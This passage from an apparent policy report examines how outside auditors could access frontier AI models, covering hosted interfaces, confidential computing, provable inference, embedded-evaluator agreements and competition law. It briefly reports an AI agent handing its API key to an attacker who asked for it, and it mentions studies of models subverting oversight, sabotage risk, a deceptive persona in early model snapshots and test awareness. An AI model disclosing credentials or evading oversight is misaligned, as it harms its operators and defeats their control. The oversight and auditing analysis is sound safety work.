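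RAND suggests two safer functions for trusted researchers. One takes a list of input numbers and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes gradients at the last layer and returns gradients at the input. With these functions, an auditor can calculate any loss that depends only on the model's outputs and search for prompts that make the model fail. But the auditor cannot train probes or steer the model, because both require access to the layers in between. It was also an open question, when RAND wrote, how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a very large number of gradients.

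An interface can also accept the auditor's own code, run it beside the weights and return a capped amount of output. Nearly every white-box technique still works this way, as long as the results are small. The auditor can train a probe, steer the model through a thousand test scenarios and take away a table of failure rates. But the auditor cannot take away the raw material, such as full sets of activations or a fine-tuned copy of the model, so outside experts cannot reanalyse it later.

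Confidential computing protects weights even from the people who operate the machine. A chip sets aside a sealed area, creates an encryption key there and never releases it, so the weights are readable only inside. In RAND's design, the sealed area runs only code that people have reviewed and signed in advance, and it outputs only the model's answers. An auditor can still send queries under these rules, but probes, gradients and steering would require a looser design in which both sides approve the audit code beforehand. The auditor then could not change an experiment immediately after seeing an odd result. The same technology could also hide the auditor's test questions from the developer.

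The hardware is not fully ready. RAND wrote in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips was immature and did not protect against physical attacks. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have since described a system in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read the data. Protecting weights is one of the system's two main purposes. In August 2026, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reported that auditors could already use hardware attestation, a chip's signed evidence of what is running on it. But the guarantee still did not cover sophisticated physical attacks on Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Charnock and colleagues wanted such tools to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone relied on them at scale. Current versions, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time.

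Logging lets auditors use any technique. It records who connected, which files they opened and what they ran, which deters theft and helps investigators if one occurs. But detailed logs show the developer what the auditor suspects, and the European Commission has a right to have logging disabled when it examines a model. A neutral party could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

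Vetting limits who can audit more than how they audit. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, everyone with access to the weights goes through extensive screening every six months. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes checking candidates' backgrounds and references, and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs. METR staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, even when both people know which model they mean. An independent academic would struggle to match these precautions, and any export controls on weights could exclude some foreign researchers.

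Legal liability is the weakest protection against a serious leak. Confidentiality agreements and rules of engagement give an honest auditor good reason to be careful, and they let the auditor use every technique, although they may restrict what it can publish. But a court cannot retrieve files that are already circulating, and few auditors could pay for the loss. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, which is still well under half the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model.

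### Proof that the audited model is the deployed one

An auditor who tests a model on the developer's servers has to trust that customers later get the same one. The developer could serve a version that is cheaper to run, or retrain the model after the audit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype, FlashProve, that could let outsiders check whether customers get the audited model without seeing the weights.

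The developer first computes a commitment, a file that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. A program called the prover then produces a proof that the committed model generated a given reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof. If an auditor records the commitment and asks for proofs during the audit, it can later demand proof that public replies came from the same model. Replies from a different model would fail the check.

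Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes around 17 seconds to check. Generating proofs needs about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary use of the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. This is a large improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best comparable checks as thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

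No developer will prove every reply at 72 times the cost, but spot checks are affordable. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing bill. If a developer used another model for 1% of replies, checking 300 replies at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one substitution. The developer must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose.

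Proofs can themselves leak weights. *Sable* (2026) describes another proof system, built for auditing open-weight models, that reveals a little about the model's calculations with each proof. Applied to a closed model, it would reveal the weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the fact they prove, so an order to supply proofs should require them to be zero-knowledge.

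FlashProve is still a prototype, and Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code all match. A valid proof shows only which model produced a reply, so an auditor would still need other evidence that the model is safe and that the developer has kept its filters on.

### Recent incidents and the weakest-link objection

Attackers have already targeted auditors. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses two incidents. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine through an AI-written app. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, which gave access to a developer's models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily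 and the credits were free, so it received no bill. The key worked only for public models.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing logins. They used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, a faulty public tool exposed unpublished test data, which mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but considers both near misses.

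METR's list of the sensitive data it handles includes model outputs, credentials and business information, but not weights, so there were probably none to steal. The incidents are still a strong argument against giving auditors copies of weights. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Few auditors could come close to the security team sizes in RAND's benchmarks, which are at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, for SL3 and about 100 people for SL4.

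Developers have weak points too. RAND noted in 2024 that Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Its list of attack routes includes suppliers, outside services and code that a company builds into its own systems.

The objection that auditors are the weakest link is much less convincing for hosted weight access than for copies, because auditors work on the developer's machines under the same restrictions as employees. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with capped output. Adding three auditors to a group of 100, the number OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face breach, would raise the total risk by about 3% if they were as likely to leak as employees, and by about 30% if they were ten times as likely. Some of RAND's specialists thought weights could not be secure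 unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and adding three people to a group that small would raise the risk by a much larger percentage.

An auditor who works with several developers is also a more tempting target than an employee of one, and may unintentionally carry know-how between them. But auditors can make developers safer too. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outsiders attacked a developer's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities.

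The case for hosted access depends on auditors meeting the same security conditions as staff. When access is voluntary, a developer can turn away auditors who don't meet them. A law or court order that removed the developer's right to refuse would have to set the conditions itself.

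## What developers' current agreements give outside evaluators

Outside evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies agreed to it. Since 2023, such agreements have expanded from short API tests to stays of weeks or months at the developers' offices. Evaluators have gained access to company records, unreleased models and staff, but much less access to the models' internals. Of the recent arrangements discussed here, only the one between OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire clearly includes work on internals, and its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers.

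### Early tests and agreements with governments

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes one of the first outside tests of a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, queried early versions of the model. It could not fine-tune them, and it did not have the version OpenAI released.

OpenAI later expanded its outside testing to more testers and more topics. In survey answers published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as outside testers. These testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking to supplement its own evaluations. According to the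 marketing firm Stan Ventures' summary of the terms at that time, assessors received funding or subsidised computing that did not depend on their results, and OpenAI checked their drafts for confidential material.

Evaluators often had little time to test models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini than with the earlier o1. METR expected that more work on elicitation would have produced higher scores, so its results were a lower bound on what the models could do.

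Governments also got their access by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Its announcement did not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models by agreement. Both institutes are public bodies, but these agreements give them no power to compel anything. When Anthropic gave the UK institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute could accept or decline that time but not require more.

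### Reviews of a developer's own evidence

Another kind of agreement gives the evaluator a developer's safety argument and the documents behind it. In autumn 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe, and asked METR to check the report.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 stayed below an internal threshold for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. For example, it asked about a deceptive persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model, and whether any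 employee had blown the whistle over the report.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems between versions. METR also reviewed the material Anthropic planned to redact from the public version. It considered how much was redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models.

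An evaluator can therefore improve a developer's public report without access to the weights. But METR could judge only the material that Anthropic volunteered or produced on request, so this kind of review would probably miss a record that nobody mentioned.

Later reviews were harsher. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be poorly calibrated. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked a large speed-up that could come before AI fully automated the research.

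For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR extended this approach to four developers in February and March 2026 and assessed each company as a whole. METR gave each developer a private report and published a developer's non-public information only after that developer had approved it.

### Who gets in, for how long and on whose equipment

In September 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House accord, which contains voluntary commitments to the US government.

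Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish than it gives METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

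The teams are small. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal AI tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Transluce gets six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both periods are longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum, although Transluce's includes the end-of-year holidays.

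Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Screening is a sensible precaution, but it would also let a developer reject a tough critic and cite security as the reason.

Evaluators work on the developers' equipment. Anthropic gives METR's team company equipment and workspace, and the team's access to internal tools resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment. OpenAI gives Transluce's team devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace, and lets the team run some of its own tools and evaluations.

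### What evaluators may do with the models

OpenAI says in general terms that evaluators may get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the assessment. The descriptions of individual projects are more useful for judging how deep the access goes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes several of them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

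| Arrangement | Subject | Access described | Work on internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have them | Depends on what those teams may do |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems, researchers | Not specified |
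| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Elicitation experiments, with no mention of fine-tuning |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety arguments | Not specified |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Yes |

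Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, which requires at least access to activations. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Skilled contractors with white-box access may well make OpenAI's models safer, but they are less useful than an auditor to a public that wants an independent verdict.

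METR's agreement with OpenAI covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. METR may query checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing. It sets its own priorities and can revise its experiments within the agreed limits. That freedom could matter a great deal, because an auditor who finds something odd can investigate it further. OpenAI's description leaves unclear whether the agreement's "elicitation experiments" include fine-tuning. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

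Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning about it would be detectable. OpenAI has promised Apollo the tools and computing power for independent tests, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo had earlier argued for outside evaluators on the grounds that tests of a finished model cannot settle questions like these, and this agreement gives it much of what it asked for. The description of the agreement doesn't mention gradients, activations or fine-tuning.

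Transluce's published terms for its work with OpenAI do not mention model weights. Its staff can read raw chains of thought from a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model or training run is safe enough. They may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

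Anthropic's researchers read and steer activations in their own studies, but a risk assessment team may not have the same permissions. EconoTimes does not report whether METR can read activations, steer them or fine-tune models.

These agreements are therefore better suited to studying training, internal use and company controls than to studying hidden triggers or test awareness, which requires white-box work. They also make results hard to repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. After Transluce's six weeks end, neither Transluce nor a sceptical colleague will be able to rerun an experiment on OpenAI's internal model without OpenAI's permission.

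### Payment, conflicts of interest and publication

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR depends on donations but acknowledges receiving free access and tokens from several developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's protocols require conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, usually a wait before someone can take a job that might conflict with earlier work.

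The rules on publication matter more to the public. Agreements differ in what the developer can remove, who settles disputes, and whether readers are told that something was removed.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs to one of them. METR can disclose that Anthropic required redactions and say whether the findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

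OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo plans two reports and may explain how redactions affect them.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results, even its most worrying ones, about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

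That committee is also the last step in disputes. Transluce first takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, though Transluce describes it as independent. An outside arbitrator, or a regulator with the right to read the full report, would be a stronger check.

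Under a further rule, Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it and the records were unavailable, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against misunderstandings and gossip, but it makes information that the company has not written down the hardest to publish.

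### What METR found and what it could publish

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what deep access by agreement can achieve. On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that dealt with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. METR based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities and put little weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

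METR could tell readers that the hidden examples were unfavorable, but could not show them. Without access to the private version, METR would presumably have rated Anthropic's monitoring more highly.

On 5 November METR reviewed another part of the same report, about AI speeding up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

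Both descriptions of the 1.97 speed-up are true. But the public wording would also have fitted a speed-up of 1.3, which would have given policymakers much less reason to worry. A reader with only the public report could not have known which figure was closer to the actual result.

METR published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

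METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

The redactions do more harm because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. If it all supported the same conclusion, a reader who trusted METR would lose little by seeing only its verdict. But another expert might read ambiguous evidence differently, and nobody outside the two organizations can check. Anthropic does have a serious reason for the redactions. Details of how a company doubled its pace would help rivals do the same, which could make the risk worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

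In October 2025, METR had thought Anthropic's redactions were small. The two cases are not directly comparable, because the first concerned a report Anthropic had written and the second concerned METR's own evidence. Still, an evaluator that sees more confidential information will probably have more it cannot publish, so deeper access does not necessarily give the public more to examine.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned about this problem in September. She thinks auditing and verification are valuable but that talk of them is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. To develop such methods, experts need to see and criticise one another's evidence, and a trusted evaluator's private judgment,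 however careful, does little to help them.

### The gap between OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

OpenAI's critics mainly object that the company delivered less than Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and with credible partners, but he concludes that it does not meet the September pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

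In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

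This condition could discourage the people an auditor most needs to hear from, because an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have to tell the company about the conversation. Interviews also help evaluators discover what to ask for, as Von Arx pointed out, since they can't request logs they don't know exist.

Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, argued that assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. OpenAI said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

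Ahmad's reply is somewhat convincing for an assessment of a narrow question. Apollo does not need access to every Slack channel to find out whether a training task rewarded deception. The reply is less convincing when the question is whether the company has told its assessors about everything relevant, because the company decides what is relevant. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. That assessment will be a better test of whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step.

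### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) made the sharpest attack on Anthropic's plan a month before METR's team started work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges flatly answered no and gave four reasons.

First, METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

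Second, METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, by Gyges' account, and only some of them work on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. The six people now at Anthropic would be about a sixth of METR's staff.

Third, METR's money is not fully separate from Anthropic's. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth a great deal. Gyges also traces links between the two organizations through donors. METR grew out of a research center funded by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects the donors expected this money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof. If the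 $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August, it is about a seventh of the total.

Fourth, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank cannot opt out of supervision.

METR's record is a partial answer to the first and third objections. Before Gyges wrote, METR had rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report. It has since called another report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's public wording understated the pace of its research. A captured evaluator would probably not publish such criticism. METR also works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so its standing does not depend on Anthropic alone.

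That record can't rule out subtler influence, such as a reluctance to suspect friends of deliberate deception. It also wouldn't satisfy the independence rules for financial auditors, which apply to relationships and money whether or not anyone has behaved badly. Rotating evaluators would partly address these problems, as would having a second organization with different donors and social circles check the same evidence.

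The objection about size is strong if METR's job is to watch everything Anthropic does, but weaker if its job is to examine selected claims. Six people with good access can investigate one training run or one risk report, but they cannot tell the public that nothing is wrong in the rest of the company. METR has previously disclaimed being an auditor or providing meaningful oversight, so some of this criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR.

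Gyges calls the fourth objection the least important of the four, but it bears most directly on compelled access. More staff, stricter conflict-of-interest rules and new donors could answer the other three without any change in the law, but they would not stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

### What happens when a developer withdraws

A developer can withdraw in several ways, some of them hard to see. It can refuse a request, approve fewer interviews, give the evaluator an older model, let an agreement lapse or not offer another. Under its published terms, Transluce can appeal a refused request and will report any refusal. The terms include no penalty for refusing and no provision for OpenAI ending the pilot early.

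The right to report refusals is the strongest protection in these agreements. Apollo Research made its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its pilot. If a developer blocks an assessment halfway through, the evaluator can then report publicly what was blocked, which might alarm customers, investors and legislators. But this protection applies only once an agreement exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* exercise even allowed companies to withdraw without the public finding out, which may have helped persuade them to join.

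An evaluator with a binding contract could in principle sue over a breach. But it would have to spend its donors' money suing a much richer company, which would probably never invite it back. Members of the public are not parties to the contract, so they normally could not enforce it.

A developer may lose little by breaking a promise of access. Two months after Altman offered employee-like access, OpenAI announced much narrower access, and the consequences so far have been critical articles and comments. The pledge may still have helped, since OpenAI might not have admitted anyone without it.

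Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would reduce evaluators' reliance on tokens and on donors with stakes in AI companies. But the developer could still refuse to admit them unless the government also legally required it to.

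## Whether competition law can force a developer to admit auditors

An outside safety evaluator that brought a competition claim against a developer for refusing it access would probably lose in the US and would need unusual facts to win in the EU. Courts and competition authorities already force some companies to deal with firms they would rather turn away, but courts impose this duty to protect competition between businesses, and developers and safety evaluators seldom compete. Where the duty applies, refusing can be expensive. In the US, a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. In Italy, the competition authority fined Google more than €102 million for refusing to make its in-car system work with another company's app.

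A company's decision not to supply another firm, which lawyers call a refusal to deal, is normally lawful, even for a monopolist. The essential facilities doctrine is an exception for a company that controls something its competitors cannot do without, such as the only bridge into a city.

### The duty to deal in US law

The doctrine began with *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), in which a group of railroads controlled the facilities that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court let the group continue only if it admitted other railroads or charged them fees that put them on nearly equal terms. The defendants were competitors acting together, but lower courts later applied the doctrine to single companies.

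*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single company that sold electricity to residents of small towns. When some towns wanted to run their own power systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. The Supreme Court found no engineering reason for the refusals and concluded that the company was protecting its monopoly.

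A decade later, a federal appeals court reviewed a $1.8 billion judgment against AT&T, which had denied a long-distance rival, MCI, connections to its local networks. Judge Cudahy (1983), in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, set out what became the leading version of the doctrine. The plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
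3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Critics find this test circular. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* points out that a plaintiff shows a facility is essential by proving the four elements, but the first element already assumes the facility is essential.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company demanded a larger share of the proceeds, then cancelled the ticket and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Court held that a jury could infer that the company was giving up immediate income to damage a smaller competitor.

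The main obstacle to such claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), or *Trinko*. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. When the competitors complained that their orders were going unfilled, regulators made Verizon pay $13 million and report on its performance. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

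The Court reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment and makes judges set prices and terms, which they do badly. It placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, whereas Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it. The ski company and Otter Tail had also refused to supply something they already sold to others, while Verizon did not sell the parts of its network to anyone and had to build new systems to share them.

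The Court added that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, and declined to adopt or reject it. In any case, it said, the doctrine serves no purpose where a government agency can compel sharing and set the terms. Congress has not given any agency that power over frontier models, so a developer cannot yet use this argument against an evaluator. If Congress did grant that power, an evaluator's antitrust claim would become even weaker.

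### The duty to deal in EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company from abusing a dominant position. The EU's Court of Justice found such an abuse in *Magill* (1995). Several broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a guide to their own programmes. They refused to license their weekly listings to Magill, a publisher that wanted to cover all the channels in one guide. Viewers wanted such a guide, only the broadcasters could supply the listings, and they had no good reason to refuse.

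The Court set a strict general test in *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* (Fåhraeus and Preti, 2026) lists the test's three conditions: access must be indispensable to the requesting firm's business, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from that firm, and the dominant company must have no objective justification for refusing. The publisher failed because it could still use the post, shops and kiosks, which counted as alternatives even if they were less convenient.

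Later judges applied these conditions more flexibly. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map of sales areas that drug companies in Germany relied on for market data. The Court held that the input a claimant wants need not already be on sale, because a potential or even hypothetical market for it is enough. In *Microsoft* (2007), rival makers of server software wanted technical information to make their products work properly with Windows. The EU's General Court treated the information as indispensable because rivals needed it to compete on an equal footing. It also held that a threat to all *effective* competition was enough, whereas *Bronner* had required the elimination of all competition from the claimant.

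The Court of Justice went further in *Android Auto*, the case behind the Italian fine. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched an app that helps drivers find and reserve charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security concerns and the resources a new template would take. Drivers could still use the app on their phones, so under *Bronner* Google would probably have won.

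In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Enel did not have to show that access was indispensable. A refusal can be abusive if the dominant company built its platform for others to use as well as itself, and if the platform makes the other firm's product more attractive. The company may refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must build the template within a reasonable time, possibly for a fee. In *Trinko*, by contrast, the need to build new systems had counted against a duty to share.

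Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025. Google argued that Android Auto was a closed system, unlike the Android operating system, but the court replied that Google had already let in other companies' apps. It also rejected Google's safety argument, partly because an internal document suggested that the refusal was a policy choice.

Colangelo (2025) said the *Android Auto* judgment may be the end of the essential facilities doctrine in the EU. Fåhraeus and Preti warn that the strict test may hardly ever apply to digital platforms again, because almost all of them depend on third parties. They think the Court should not extend the ruling to other industries, where it could discourage investment.

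EU law also differs from *Trinko* on the effect of regulation. Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, explains that since *Slovak Telekom* (2021), a company with a regulatory duty to give access cannot rely on the strict *Bronner* conditions. An access law could therefore make a competition claim easier in the EU and harder in the US. The AI Act probably does not make claims easier for evaluators, because it lets the Commission obtain access for itself and the experts it appoints, whereas the telecoms rules gave access to competing firms.

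### An evaluator's claim, element by element

Suppose an independent evaluator asks a leading developer for six weeks of hosted weight access. The evaluator wants to steer the model's activations to see whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. It offers to pay for the computing and to go through the same security checks as staff. The developer refuses and tells the evaluator to use the public API.

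The evaluator must first show that the developer is dominant. In the EU, dominance is unlikely but possible below a market share of 40%, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). US courts usually expect a much larger share. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares change quickly. OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023. An evaluator could therefore have a plausible case against one developer and none against another whose model is just as dangerous.

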